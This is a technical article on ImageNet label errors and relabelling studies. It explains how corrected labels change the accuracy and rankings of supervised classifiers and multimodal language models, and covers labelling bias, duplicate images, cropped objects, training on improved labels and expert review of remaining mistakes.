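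$$\frac{\Delta M}{\Delta T} = 1 + \frac{\Delta L - \Delta F}{\Delta T}$$

If the slope is 0.51, $L - F$ falls by 0.49 points for every point of top-1 accuracy. So about half of the gain among the stronger models came from losing less credit for valid answers or from getting more credit for invalid ones. (This is approximate, because ReaL accuracy leaves out the 3,163 images without a ReaL label.)

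The two best single models in the comparison, Noisy Student and BiT-L, had top-1 accuracies of 88.38% and 87.55% on the original labels. The gap of 0.83 points, or about 400 images, is too large to be sampling error. On ReaL they scored 90.55% and 90.54%, a difference of a handful of images. ReaL may slightly favour BiT-L, because BiT-L's predictions were used to propose the candidate labels and Noisy Student's were not. Even so, Noisy Student's lead on the original labels is very weak evidence that it recognises more than BiT-L.

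Beyer and colleagues also scored the original labels as if they were a model's predictions. The labels scored 90.02% on ReaL, less than either of those two models. A model that reproduced every original label would therefore beat Noisy Student by 11.6 points on top-1 accuracy but score half a point lower on ReaL. As top-1 accuracy approaches 100%, ReaL accuracy must level off and eventually fall.

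Training a network for longer can lower its ReaL accuracy without a matching drop in top-1 accuracy. When Beyer's team trained ResNet-152 for 270 passes through the data instead of 90, its top-1 accuracy rose from 78.0% to 78.3% but its ReaL accuracy fell from 84.1% to 83.8%. These differences are small, but the effect was clearer for a ResNet-50 trained for 900 passes instead of 90. Its ReaL accuracy fell by 0.9 points, while its top-1 accuracy barely changed (from 76.0% to 75.9%).

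### How both studies can be right

Shankar's linear relationship and Beyer's falling slope are compatible. The models keep their ranking as long as the slope is positive, and Beyer's slope is still positive at 0.51. A shallower slope only shrinks the gaps between models, leaving some too small to matter.

The studies also tested different models. The newest models Shankar and colleagues tested date from 2018, and the flattening is strongest among later models. They warned that top-1 accuracy might not remain a good predictor of multi-label accuracy.

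Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, tested 962 models and found a pattern that fits both results. They counted how many of each model's top-1 errors were valid labels for something else in the photograph. As accuracy increased, this number first rose and then fell. Weak models often predict labels that match nothing in the photograph. Better models usually predict a label for something present, but often not for the object ImageNet recorded. The strongest models increasingly predict the recorded label. Multi-label accuracy therefore rises at least as fast as top-1 accuracy while the number of these errors is growing, and more slowly once it shrinks.

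Among images with at least one valid label, Shankar's reviewers accepted the original label about 98% of the time, compared with 90% for ReaL. A model that matches more of the original labels will therefore nearly always score higher on Shankar's new labels, but may not on ReaL's.

### What it takes for ResNet-18 to overtake ResNet-50

When Northcutt and colleagues corrected or removed the label errors they had found, the ranking of their 34 models was essentially unchanged, though their work is often cited as evidence that label errors upset rankings. ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 only after they changed the mix of images.

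They first dropped the 1,488 flagged images for which their workers had not agreed on a single class. That left 48,512 images, including 1,428 to which the workers had given a new label, or 2.9%. They then calculated how each model would score if they randomly discarded images whose labels they had not changed, so that the relabelled images made up a growing share *N* of the test. If a model's accuracy is $A_C$ on the relabelled images and $A_B$ on the others, its expected score is

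$$N A_C + (1 - N) A_B$$

"Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks" reports that ResNet-18 overtakes ResNet-50 in accuracy on the corrected labels when the share of mislabelled images, $N$, reaches 9%. The "6%" in the paper's summary is the difference between 2.9% and 9%, in percentage points. The share of mislabelled images therefore has to triple, which requires removing about 69% of the other images.

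Even 9% looks too low, judging by the team's own scores. On the relabelled images, ResNet-18 scored 82.4%, while two versions of ResNet-50 scored 73.7% and 66.8%. At $N = 9\%$, the larger gap gives ResNet-18 an advantage of $0.09 \times 15.6 = 1.4$ points in overall accuracy. For the models to cross there, ResNet-50 could lead by no more than about 1.5 points on the remaining images, but its usual lead is several times that. Beyer's team lists ResNet-50 at 76.1% top-1 accuracy, and Stock and Cisse's error rate for ResNet-18 implies 68.6%. With a lead of that size, the formula puts the crossing at a much higher share of mislabelled images.

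The 1,428 images are also an unusual sample, because a ResNet-50 helped select them and proposed their new labels. On these images, NASNet-Large falls from first place on the original labels to 29th on the new ones, and ResNet-18 rises from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more of the systematic errors, but size can't be the whole explanation, because AlexNet, one of the weakest models, comes last on the new labels, and the two versions of ResNet-50 come 2nd and 28th.

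Some of the new labels are probably wrong too. Volkov and colleagues rescored EVA-02 on 1,398 images that had a single new label in Northcutt's data. Its accuracy was 56% against the crowd's corrections and 70% against ReImageNet's labels.

The experiment shows that models with similar overall scores can behave very differently on mislabelled images. NASNet-Large repeated the wrong label on 19.6% of these images and ResNet-18 on 6.5%. But the experiment doesn't show that ResNet-18 is the better classifier on ImageNet, or that it would be on another dataset with more label errors.

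### Results for newer models

In the most recent comparison, Volkov and colleagues scored ten models of several kinds on the 48,114 images with a valid class in ReImageNet. They accepted equivalent names, such as "laptop" and "notebook", under both sets of labels.

| Model | Type | Original labels | ReImageNet | Change | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Supervised | 91.33% | 91.38% | +0.05 | 1 → 1 |
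| EfficientNet-L2 | Supervised | 89.82% | 90.52% | +0.70 | 2 → 2 |
| EfficientNetV2 | Supervised | 87.07% | 88.23% | +1.16 | 3 → 5 |
| SigLIP2-g | Vision-language | 86.74% | 88.99% | +2.25 | 4 → 3 |
| DINOv3 | Nearest neighbours | 86.49% | 87.69% | +1.20 | 5 → 7 |
| SigLIP2 | Vision-language | 85.82% | 88.43% | +2.61 | 6 → 4 |
| SigLIP | Vision-language | 84.87% | 87.86% | +2.99 | 7 → 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal language | 72.54% | 77.64% | +5.10 | 8 → 8 |
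| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal language | 70.95% | 77.04% | +6.09 | 9 → 9 |
| Gemma 4 | Multimodal language | 69.48% | 74.87% | +5.39 | 10 → 10 |

EfficientNet-L2 is the network that Beyer's team tested as Noisy Student. DINOv3 learned from images without labels, but here it classifies a photograph by finding the 11 most similar ImageNet training images and using their labels. So it also depends on ImageNet's labels, and it gains about as little as the supervised models.

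With corrected labels, the accuracy gap between EVA-02 and GPT-5.4 falls from 18.8 points to 13.7, so more than a quarter of it came from the original labels. Both figures leave out the 1,886 images that show nothing on the class list. EVA-02 matched the original label on about 75% of those images and GPT-5.4 on about 40%, so the original gap on all 50,000 images was larger, at 19.4 points.

The earlier study of 625 classes by Kisel and colleagues makes it possible to calculate lost and false credit exactly, because it reports how often each model was right under both sets of labels at once:

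| Model | Lost credit | False credit | Change with new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 5.8% − 0.1% = 5.7% | 5.8% | −0.1 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 6.5% | 5.2% | +1.3 |
| SigLIP2-g | 7.5% | 4.5% | +3.0 |
| GPT-4o | 9.6% | 3.6% | +6.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 10.8% | 2.9% | +7.9 |

EVA-02's score hardly changes, but more than 11% of its answers are right under one set of labels and wrong under the other. Under the original labels, Qwen3-VL loses nearly four times as much credit as it wrongly receives. Unlike ReImageNet's comparison, this study counts any answer as correct on images without a valid class, which explains some of the lost credit in this table and is one reason this study's gains are larger.

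Wrong labels explain only part of GPT-5.4's deficit against EVA-02. On the 28,685 images where ReImageNet has a single label that matches the original, EVA-02 scores 96.9% and GPT-5.4 scores 80.9%. On the 2,763 images where ReImageNet replaces the original label with a single different one, GPT-5.4 leads 46.1% to 35.6%. The first group has about ten times as many images, so EVA-02 stays well ahead overall.

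### One model, four sets of new labels

Volkov and colleagues also scored EVA-02 and GPT-5.4 on older re-annotations, which cover different numbers of validation images. Each model's accuracy on the original labels is almost the same across these sets of images, about 90.7% for EVA-02 and 71.3% for GPT-5.4. Nearly all the variation below therefore comes from the labels and from which images each team left out.

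| New labels | Original labels, scored as guesses | EVA-02 | GPT-5.4 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shankar and colleagues | 97.7% | 96.3% | 78.2% | 18.1 |
| ReaL | 90.0% | 91.4% | 77.5% | 13.9 |
| ReImageNet | 91.4% | 91.4% | 77.6% | 13.7 |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 84.7% | 84.7% | 73.9% | 10.9 |

EVA-02's accuracy ranges from 85% to 96%, depending on who relabelled the images. Its score is always close to the one the original ImageNet labels get on the same re-annotation, which suggests that the score depends largely on how much the annotators agreed with ImageNet. The lowest score, 84.7%, deserves the least weight because it rests on untrained workers' choices between similar classes. But EVA-02's scores on ReImageNet and Shankar's labels also differ by five points, even though people who had studied the classes produced both sets, so corrected labels do not yet give a single agreed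 figure for a model's accuracy.

They agree much more on how the models rank. On all four, EVA-02 is far ahead of GPT-5.4, which is followed by Qwen3-VL and then Gemma 4. The size of EVA-02's lead is less certain.

### Turning a language model's answer into a class

The scores of multimodal language models also depend on how researchers ask the question. In the ReImageNet comparison, GPT-5.4 and the other language models answered in free text, which the researchers then matched to the nearest class name. Either the answer or the matching can introduce an error. For example, Qwen3-VL called a photograph of a lens cap a "camera lens", a reasonable description but not an ImageNet class.

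Kisel and colleagues compared free text with a prompt that lists all 1,000 classes. They scored the answers to that prompt in two ways. One counted any answer that was not on the list as wrong, and the other replaced it with the nearest class name. These are the results on their corrected labels for 625 classes:

| Model | Free text | List, exact match | List, nearest name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.6% | 81.3% | 82.4% |
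| Qwen3-VL | 76.7% | 71.4% | 74.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 70.6% | 52.8% | 62.8% |
| InternVL3.5 | 68.2% | 72.4% | 72.6% |

InternVL3.5 ranks last with free-text answers but second when answers must match the list exactly. LLaVA-OneVision scores poorly with the list partly because it gave answers outside the list on 27% of images, compared with 1% for InternVL3.5. Changing the answer format shifts LLaVA-OneVision's score by almost 18 points, about twice as much as correcting the labels does.

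The format also affects comparisons with supervised models. GPT-4o trails EVA-02 by 12.5 points when it answers in free text, and by 7.7 when it sees the list of classes and the researchers map its stray answers to a class. If GPT-5.4 gained as much from the same change, its gap to EVA-02 on ReImageNet would be about 9 points instead of 13.7. But Qwen3-VL does better with free text, so GPT-5.4 might not improve.

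Multiple-choice questions make the task far easier. On a sample of 625 images, GPT-4o picked the original label 99.6% of the time when the other three options were random classes. It scored 90.7% when the other options were classes that EVA-02 tends to confuse with the right answer, and 74.7% when it had to choose from all 1,000 classes. Comparing the 99.6% with EVA-02's top-1 accuracy of about 90% would make GPT-4o look like the better classifier, but EVA-02 had to choose from all 1,000 classes.

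Smaller choices about how to query a model also affect its score. When Kisel's team asked Qwen3-VL for a class number instead of a name, its accuracy on the original labels fell from 64% to 48%. They also sent GPT-4o ten images per request. Its accuracy was 76% when the images came from random classes and 86% when all ten came from the same class, because it tended to give every image in a request the same label. Sorting the validation images by class before sending them could therefore unintentionally raise the score by ten points.

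The finding that language models gain more than supervised models from corrected labels still holds. GPT-4o gains 5.9 to 6.7 points across the three answer formats in the table, and Qwen3-VL gains 7.5 to 7.9. Changing the format mostly raises or lowers a model's scores under both sets of labels by similar amounts.

### Which comparisons hold

The ReImageNet comparison ranks ten models, and correcting the labels reverses the order of four of the 45 possible pairs. Each time, a vision-language model overtakes EfficientNetV2 or DINOv3, both of which use ImageNet's training labels. Two of the new leads are only about 0.2 points, which is too small to be sure of, but SigLIP2-g leads EfficientNetV2 and SigLIP2 leads DINOv3 by more than 0.7 points.

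Top-1 accuracy ranks two supervised models fairly reliably when the gap between them is large. Leads of several points have nearly always remained after relabelling, but Noisy Student's 0.8-point lead over BiT-L disappeared. When a supervised model is compared with a vision-language model, even a lead of more than a point is unreliable. EfficientNetV2 was 1.25 points ahead of SigLIP2 on the original labels but is slightly behind on the corrected ones.

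Models have about the same multi-label accuracy on crowded photographs as on others, even though accepting any of several labels could make crowded photographs too easy. GPT-5.4 scores 77.9% on images with one valid label and 79.0% on those with six or more, and EVA-02 scores 91.5% and 92.3%.

The ranking of the top models changes when each image contains only one labelled object. Volkov and colleagues cropped 38,628 such images from the validation images, keeping as much of the background as they could. SigLIP2-g came first with 78.9%, and EVA-02 fell from first to third with 77.8%, just behind SigLIP2. This test changes the images as well as the labels, and cropping may put supervised models at a disadvantage because they trained on whole photographs. Still, EVA-02's first place on the full images does not show that it is the best model at recognising a single object.

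The original labels exaggerate how far multimodal language models trail supervised models, and all four re-annotations narrow the gap. Its true size is still unclear, because the choice of labels and the answer format can each change it by several points. Two language models are comparable only if researchers gave them the same prompt and converted their answers in the same way, and even then the result may favour the model that handles that format better.

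## Whether models gain accuracy by learning labelling bias

Correcting the labels raises GPT-5.4's accuracy by five points and EVA-02's by almost nothing. One possible reason is that supervised models can learn labelling bias from the training images. But a model can also match the original label for good reasons, such as naming the main object in a photograph, and it is hard to tell whether a match comes from bias or from a good reason.

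### How ordinary training teaches the bias

For each training image, a supervised model gives every class a probability, and the training procedure penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the recorded label. Take a group of photographs that look alike to the model. Let $q_k$ be the share of them with the recorded label *k*, and $p_k$ the probability that the model gives that label. The average penalty is

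$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_k$$

*Re-labeling ImageNet* (Yun, Oh and colleagues, 2021) points out that the expected loss is smallest when $p_k = q_k$ for every label $k$. The model therefore learns how often ImageNet used each label for a given kind of picture. If ImageNet gave half of those pictures one valid label and half another, the model learns to give each label a probability of 50%.

The model's first guess is then the most common label in the group, which matches the original label with probability $\max_k q_k$. Suppose that 55% of photographs with a desk and a monitor are labelled "desk" and the rest are labelled "monitor". A model that always answers "desk" scores 55% on them. Now suppose that half of these photographs are wide shots, 80% of which are labelled "desk", and half are close-ups, 30% of which are labelled "desk". A model that answers "desk" for wide shots and "monitor" for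 close-ups scores 75%, which is 20 points higher, although both models recognise the desk and the monitor in every photograph.

The same holds for any cue *c*, such as framing, lighting or background:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\max_k q_k(c)\Big] \;\ge\; \max_k \mathbb{E}_c\big[q_k(c)\big]$$

The left side is the best top-1 accuracy possible for a model that can use the cue, and the right side is the best possible without it. An extra cue never lowers the best possible accuracy, and raises it whenever the cue changes which label is most likely. A more powerful network can use subtler cues, which may explain some of its advantage over a weaker one.

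### An oracle that picks at random

Beyer and colleagues compared real models with an "unbiased oracle", an imaginary model that knows all the ReaL labels of an image and picks one at random. They calculated its expected accuracy for each class, using only images whose original label was among the ReaL labels. They then set aside the classes where it scored 90% or more, which have little ambiguity, and the fine-grained animal classes, where their raters had made many mistakes. That left 253 classes, including these five:

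| Original label | Oracle | Noisy Student | Assemble-ResNet-152 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer | 29.9% | 71.1% | 71.1% | 60.0% |
| Convertible | 73.0% | 97.6% | 95.2% | 78.6% |
| Muzzle | 73.8% | 100.0% | 90.0% | 55.0% |
| Cucumber | 74.2% | 93.2% | 88.6% | 70.5% |
| Swing | 87.5% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 72.0% |

The oracle does badly on desktop computers because 87% of those images also show a monitor and 78% a keyboard. On these images, Noisy Student matches the original label more than twice as often as the oracle. When Beyer's team sorted each model's 253 accuracies from highest to lowest, the best models scored higher than the oracle at every rank. They concluded that a significant fraction of progress on ImageNet came from exploiting labelling biases.

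A high score on one class is weak evidence that a model has learned labelling bias, because the model can get it by favouring that class. A model that answered "desktop computer" for every office scene would score 100% on that class and fail on the office scenes labelled "desk" or "monitor". VGG-16, a weak model, scores 60% on desktop computers, twice the oracle's figure, and may just favour that answer. The curve for all 253 classes is better evidence, because favouring one class usually lowers accuracy on another. It is still imperfect, because a model that favours "muzzle" over "German shepherd" gains accuracy on a class in the comparison and loses it on one that Beyer's team left out.

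Most of the models' advantage over the oracle probably comes from images with several objects, because models barely beat chance at choosing between some near-duplicate classes. But the oracle ignores which object is most prominent, so a model can beat it on those images just by naming the main object.

Models favour large objects. Volkov and colleagues found that, on images with several valid labels, EVA-02 named the object with the largest box 59% of the time, the second-largest, where there was one, 33%, and the fifth-largest 10%. GPT-5.4 shows the same pattern, with 51%, 27% and 8%. Since GPT-5.4 probably didn't learn this from ImageNet's labels, favouring large objects seems to be a normal way of describing pictures.

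### When the label is not the main object

A model can't match the original label by picking the most prominent object when that label names something other than the main object. Tsipras and colleagues identified 650 such images by asking workers to choose the main object in each photograph. Models still matched the original label on these images much more often than if they had named one of the objects at random.

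The photographs of pickelhaubes, where workers often chose the military uniform instead of the spiked helmet, show how this could happen. Tsipras's team suggest that models have learned that uniforms often appear in pickelhaube photographs, but pickelhaubes rarely appear in photographs labelled "military uniform". Suppose 800 of 1,000 training images labelled "pickelhaube" also show a uniform, and 20 of 1,000 labelled "military uniform" also show a pickelhaube. Then about 98% of the images that show both are labelled "pickelhaube", and a model is most accurate on them if it always gives that answer.

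This strategy helps a model match ImageNet's labels, but it isn't necessarily a sign of bias. A spiked helmet is much more unusual than a uniform, so a person writing a caption might mention it first even if the uniform takes up more of the picture. Tsipras's team tested only supervised models, so we can't tell from their experiment whether a model trained without ImageNet's labels would make the same choice.

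ReImageNet offers a small comparison of this kind. Its annotators could mark an object as "dominant" if they noticed it immediately, whatever its size. There are 323 images with several valid labels on which all the dominant objects belong to one class. The table gives each model's accuracy on images with a single valid label, and then how often it named the dominant class on these 323:

| Model | One valid label | Dominant object among several |
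|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 74.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.9% | 79.6% |
| SigLIP2-g | 89.7% | 75.9% |
| EVA-02 | 91.5% | 74.3% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 90.8% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 76.0% | 67.8% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 88.8% | 63.2% |

EVA-02 leads GPT-5.4 by 14 points on the original labels but trails it by five on these 323 images. If supervised models matched more of the original labels because they were better at finding the main object, they should lead here too. The five-point gap could be chance in a sample this small, but EfficientNetV2's 16-point deficit almost certainly isn't. On images with several valid labels, 87% to 91% of the supervised models' answers are correct for something in the picture, but the models choose a different object from the one that people notice first.

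Qwen3-VL doesn't fit this pattern, and dominance is a matter of judgement. The annotators also began marking dominance partway through the project, so the 323 images may not be typical. Still, the result makes it less likely that prominence alone explains supervised models' high scores on the original labels.

### Wrong labels that models repeat

In all these cases the original label is valid, and the model only has to choose it over other valid labels. Matching an invalid label is harder to defend. Volkov and colleagues' accuracy figures imply that EVA-02 received at least 2.85 points of false credit by repeating at least 1,370 of the 4,150 original labels that the annotators rejected.

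The same calculation works for the other models. The minimum is the number of original labels a model matched, less its valid answers on images where the original label is valid. (This assumes that the scores on both sets of labels treat equivalent names in the same way.)

| Model | Type | Rejected labels repeated, at least |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Supervised | 1,370 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | Supervised | 1,110 |
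| EfficientNetV2 | Supervised | 860 |
| DINOv3 | Nearest neighbours | 830 |
| SigLIP2-g | Vision-language | 580 |
| SigLIP2 | Vision-language | 440 |
| SigLIP | Vision-language | 280 |
| GPT-5.4, Qwen3-VL, Gemma 4 | Multimodal language | 0 |

The four models that use ImageNet's training labels have the highest minimums. DINOv3 learned its image representations without labels, so it can repeat a rejected label only because similar training photographs also have that label.

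GPT-5.4's minimum is zero, but it could have repeated a rejected label on up to about 2,320 images, since it gave a valid answer on the other 1,830. Each minimum is too low by the number of images on which the model named a valid object other than the one ImageNet recorded. Language models do this more often, so the calculation understates their repetitions more. The exact false-credit figures from the smaller study by Kisel and colleagues are a fairer comparison, and they show the same order with a smaller gap, at 5.8% of images for EVA-02, 3.6% for GPT-4o and 2.9% for Qwen3-VL.

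GPT-4o's 3.6% also suggests that a model can match many rejected labels without learning ImageNet's labelling bias. Some photographs look like the wrong class, as with the two desert snakes. Models that learn from web pages may have seen the same mistaken captions that caused ImageNet's searches to return the wrong images.

The other possibility is that some of the rejected labels were right. ReImageNet's annotators were not wildlife experts, and the group later judged more than a quarter of the single-label corrections from its earlier project completely wrong. If a quarter of the 4,150 rejections were also mistakes, they could account for up to about 1,000 of EVA-02's 1,370 matches, and those matches would be correct answers. That estimate is probably too high, because the earlier figure came from a first pass over the hardest images, and a new correction can be wrong without the original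 label being right. Luccioni and Rolnick's wildlife experts also rejected about the same share of labels as ReImageNet's annotators. Some of the 1,370 matches are probably correct, but finding out how many would require a blind expert review of those images.

### The same photograph with two labels

In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) found that 797 validation images, 1.6% of the total, have at least one exact copy in the training set. Every copy has a different label from the validation image, evidently because ImageNet's builders removed duplicates within each class but not between classes.

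These photographs happen to test whether a model has memorised its training labels, because a model that repeats the label it remembers will be marked wrong. Vasudevan's team removed the 831 copies from the training set and retrained both a ResNet-50 and ViT-3B, a much larger network pretrained on a huge private collection of images.

| Model | Copies in training | Top-1, all images | Top-1, duplicated images | Multi-label, all images | Multi-label, duplicated images |
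|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Kept | 76.0% | 26.9% | 84.8% | 80.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Removed | 76.0% | 40.2% | 84.6% | 82.1% |
| ViT-3B | Kept | 89.5% | 42.5% | 97.8% | 93.4% |
| ViT-3B | Removed | 89.4% | 45.1% | 97.4% | 94.0% |

ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy on the duplicated photographs rose by 13 points, so it had learned the recorded labels of particular photographs. Its multi-label accuracy rose by only two points, which is about six images because the multi-label figures cover only 320 of the photographs. The model could correctly name something in most of these photographs either way, and mostly just changed which name it gave. Often both names were right, since 66% of the training labels that Vasudevan's team could check were valid for the photograph.

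Here the remembered labels lowered top-1 accuracy, whereas labelling bias is supposed to raise it. They also had no visible effect on the overall score. A gain of 13 points on 797 images adds only 0.2 points overall, and ResNet-50 lost about as much on other images, perhaps through ordinary variation between training runs. The duplicates show that a supervised model can memorise an arbitrary choice between labels, but they can account for little of any model's accuracy.

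Near-duplicate images in the training and validation sets might raise accuracy more. Vasudevan's team often found training images from the same photo shoot as a validation image, or cropped and processed versions of one. When both images have the same label, a model that has memorized the training image is more likely to match the label on the validation image. The team didn't remove these images and retrain, so no one knows how large this effect is.

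### Objects without their surroundings

A model that relies on the scene to predict the recorded label should have trouble when it sees only one object. Volkov and colleagues cut out every box their annotators had drawn, producing 96,051 tight crops that average a third of the photograph's area. They also made the larger crops on which SigLIP2-g beat EVA-02, which each contain one labelled object and keep 82% of the photograph on average.

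| Model | Whole image | Larger crops | Tight crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.4% | 77.8% | 58.0% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 90.5% | 77.3% | 59.1% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 88.3% | 76.7% | 63.7% |
| DINOv3 | 87.8% | 74.4% | 55.4% |
| SigLIP2-g | 89.0% | 78.9% | 71.4% |
| Gemma 4 | 75.4% | 65.8% | 59.7% |

EVA-02 loses 33 points on the tight crops, SigLIP2-g loses 18 and Gemma 4 loses 16. All three lose accuracy because many of the crops are small and blurred, and because a model must identify the one object in a tight crop, whereas naming any object in a whole image counts as correct. These difficulties affect every model, so they don't explain why the supervised models lose the most.

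Volkov's team think accuracy probably drops because supervised models train on whole photographs and rarely on small, tightly cropped objects. DINOv3's results support this, since it learned its image features without labels and still loses 32 points, probably because it compares each crop with whole training photographs. A change in the type of image can therefore cause a large drop by itself.

But supervised models are usually trained on crops. Under the standard procedure, each training example is a random crop covering between 8% and 100% of a photograph, with the label of the whole photograph. Yun and colleagues estimated that 8% of these crops don't overlap the labelled object. They also found that for fewer than a quarter of the crops, the area shared with the object's box was more than half of the total area the two cover. One of their examples is a photograph labelled "ox" that also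 shows a barn. A crop showing only the barn still has the label "ox", so training rewards a model for predicting the photograph's label instead of what the crop shows.

Chen and colleagues report a possible effect of this. When they ran EVA-02 on several regions of a photograph labelled "guinea pig", the model gave that label a probability of about 0.7 for every region, even an irrelevant one. This is a single example, but it is consistent with the large drop on tight crops.

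The larger crops are a better test because they look more like ordinary photographs. The supervised models lose 12 to 14 points on them and SigLIP2-g loses 10, a much smaller difference than on the tight crops. So supervised models probably do depend more on the scene, but most of their extra loss on tight crops could come from the cropping itself. Depending on the scene is also different from learning labelling bias, because a kitchen is good evidence that a blurred white box is a dishwasher.

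### Training on better labels

Changing the training labels is a more direct test. If supervised models learn only what objects look like, better training labels should raise accuracy on both the original and the corrected test labels. If they also learn which label ImageNet tends to use, better training labels should raise accuracy less on the original test labels, or even lower it.

Beyer and colleagues first tried the simplest repair, deleting training images with suspect labels. They divided the training set into ten parts, trained BiT-L on nine of them and used it to label the tenth, repeating this until every image had a prediction from a model that hadn't trained on it. They then dropped the images whose label differed from the prediction, about 10% of the training set. They also replaced the usual output, in which the probabilities of all classes add up to one, with a separate yes-or-no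 output for each class (trained with a sigmoid loss), so that a model could predict both "desk" and "monitor" for the same image.

Yun and colleagues kept all the training images and relabelled them with a method called ReLabel. They ran EfficientNet-L2 over each image and stored its class scores for every square of a 15 by 15 grid. During training, each random crop got a label from the scores in its part of the grid, so a crop of a barn could be labelled "barn". This raised ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy from 77.5% to 78.9%. Accuracy was 78.5% with several labels per image but no locations, and 78.4% with one label per crop. A single new label for the whole image brought no improvement.

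ReLabel's labels come from EfficientNet-L2, which was trained on ImageNet's labels, so they inherit some of the bias in ImageNet. Chen and colleagues show a photograph labelled "Chesapeake Bay retriever" with boxes around four objects. ReLabel's top label is the retriever for all four, while Chen and colleagues' method labels the other three as a drake, a minivan and a garden cart.

Chen and colleagues' method first finds regions that look like separate objects, without using labels. It then trains a small classifier only on regions that match the image's original label, so that the classifier learns "pug" from the dog and not from the park bench beside it. The method then applies this classifier to every region. Chen and colleagues find two or more confident labels on 20.5% of the training images. They train new models on all these labels together with the original one.

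The table compares each change with ordinary training of the same network. The ReLabel figures are Chen's measurements, which include both scores. The ViT models are vision transformers, a newer type of network than ResNets.

| Training change | Network | Original labels | ReaL labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyer: deleted images and yes-or-no outputs | ResNet-50, 900 passes | +2.6 | +2.5 |
| Beyer: the same | ResNet-152, 900 passes | +2.2 | +2.2 |
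| Yun: labels for each crop | ResNet-50 | +0.7 | +0.9 |
| Chen: several labels per image | ResNet-50 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Chen: the same | ResNet-101 | +0.9 | +2.0 |
| Chen: the same | ViT-small | +0.6 | +1.1 |
| Chen: the same | ViT-base | −0.3 | +0.6 |
| Chen: the same | ViT-large | −0.3 | +0.7 |

Beyer's changes raise ImageNet accuracy and ReaL accuracy by about the same amount. Across three networks and three lengths of training, the two gains never differ by more than 0.4 points. The gains are largest after 900 passes through the data, by which point ordinary training has begun to lower ReaL accuracy. This suggests that long training on the original labels teaches a model some of their errors.

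Deleting images may not remove labelling bias, though. If BiT-L has learned to predict "desk" for office scenes, the filter drops office scenes labelled "monitor", even though that label is also valid. The remaining office scenes would then be labelled "desk" more consistently. That may be why filtering improves the original score as much as the corrected one.

With Chen's labels, by contrast, all five networks improve on ReaL, while only the three smallest improve or hold steady on the original labels and the two largest lose accuracy. ViT-base matches about 150 fewer original labels than before, but more of its predictions are valid. Part of its top-1 accuracy under ordinary training apparently came from predicting which valid label an image had been given, or from reproducing invalid labels.

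The losses of 0.3 points are small, but they recur at higher resolution. There, ViT-base loses 0.4 points on the original labels and gains 0.6 on ReaL, while ViT-large loses 0.7 on the original labels and gains nothing on ReaL. Chen's team suspect that their training settings, taken from single-label training, don't suit the larger networks. Poor settings would probably lower both scores, so they explain ViT-large's disappointing results better than they explain a fall on the original labels with a rise on ReaL.

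Training on several labels per image may also make a model worse at identifying the main object, and it would then miss some legitimate matches with the original label. Chen's method limits this by always giving the original label full weight. When the team trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels alone, its top-1 accuracy was 0.2 points lower than with ordinary training and its ReaL accuracy was 0.2 points higher.

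Models can also learn patterns in corrected labels. When two classes name the same object, ReaL often applies both. For example, 153 of the 175 images labelled "sunglass" are also labelled "sunglasses". Chen's team added the missing label from 34 such pairs to their training labels, at rates taken from ReaL, and ResNet-50's ReaL accuracy rose by another 0.2 to 0.3 points. They left this step out of their main results because training on ReaL's statistics may give a model an unfair advantage when it is tested on ReaL.

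## Expert review of the mistakes that remain

A model's correct answer still counts as a mistake, even under corrected labels, if no annotator thought to list it. To find out how often this happens, several research groups have reviewed models' supposed mistakes one at a time.

As a follow-up to their relabelling, Beyer and colleagues showed raters predictions that counted as wrong under either the original labels or ReaL, along with the supposedly correct labels and example images of those classes. The raters decided whether the model had made a clear mistake, had been right after all, or had given an answer they couldn't judge.

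Under both sets of labels, stronger models made clear mistakes steadily less often, which is good evidence that recognition was improving. The raters accepted many of the answers counted as wrong under the original labels, but far fewer of those counted as wrong under ReaL. Beyer's team concluded that ReaL had removed more than half of the original labelling mistakes. But for the strongest models, undecidable cases were about equally common under both sets. Most involved similar classes that non-experts can't tell apart, and the team thought measuring progress on them might require experts.

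### A panel reviews 676 mistakes

Vasudevan and colleagues formed a panel of five reviewers who studied the class definitions closely. They first tested ViT-3B, the 3-billion-parameter vision transformer from their experiment with duplicate photographs, on the 20,000 validation images that Shankar's team had labelled. The model had a top-1 accuracy of 89.5% on the full validation set and a multi-label accuracy of 96.3% on the 20,000 images, which left 676 apparent mistakes.

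Of these 676 answers, 221 had never been judged, because none of the models in Shankar's study had given them. All five panel members assessed each one, using Shankar's labelling guide and looking through the validation images of a class to see what it covered. When they disagreed, the minority made its case before a final vote, and a tie counted as "unclear". In one case, the model had labelled a yellow car a taxi, though nothing else about the car suggested one. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, found pictures of the city's taxis with the same car model and number-plate design, and accepted the answer.

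For 140 of the 221 new answers, the panel either accepted the model's answer or found fault with the original label. It then re-examined the remaining 536 mistakes to sort them by type, and removed another 158 from the list. At most 81 of those 158 could be new answers, so Shankar's reviewers had already judged at least 77 of them wrong. Those reviewers wrote their guide only after their first round of labelling, and some of their early decisions contradicted it.

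Of the 676 supposed mistakes, 298 (44%) were correct or unclear answers, or involved a faulty original label. That left 378 real mistakes and raised ViT-3B's multi-label accuracy to 97.9%. (A flow chart in the paper gives slightly different counts, 294 and 382.) For example, the model answered "cassette" for a photograph labelled "tape player", and "fly" for one labelled "bee" that shows a bee fly, a kind of fly. The paper's title comes from a photograph of an unbaked bagel that is labelled "dough" in ImageNet and that the model called a bagel.

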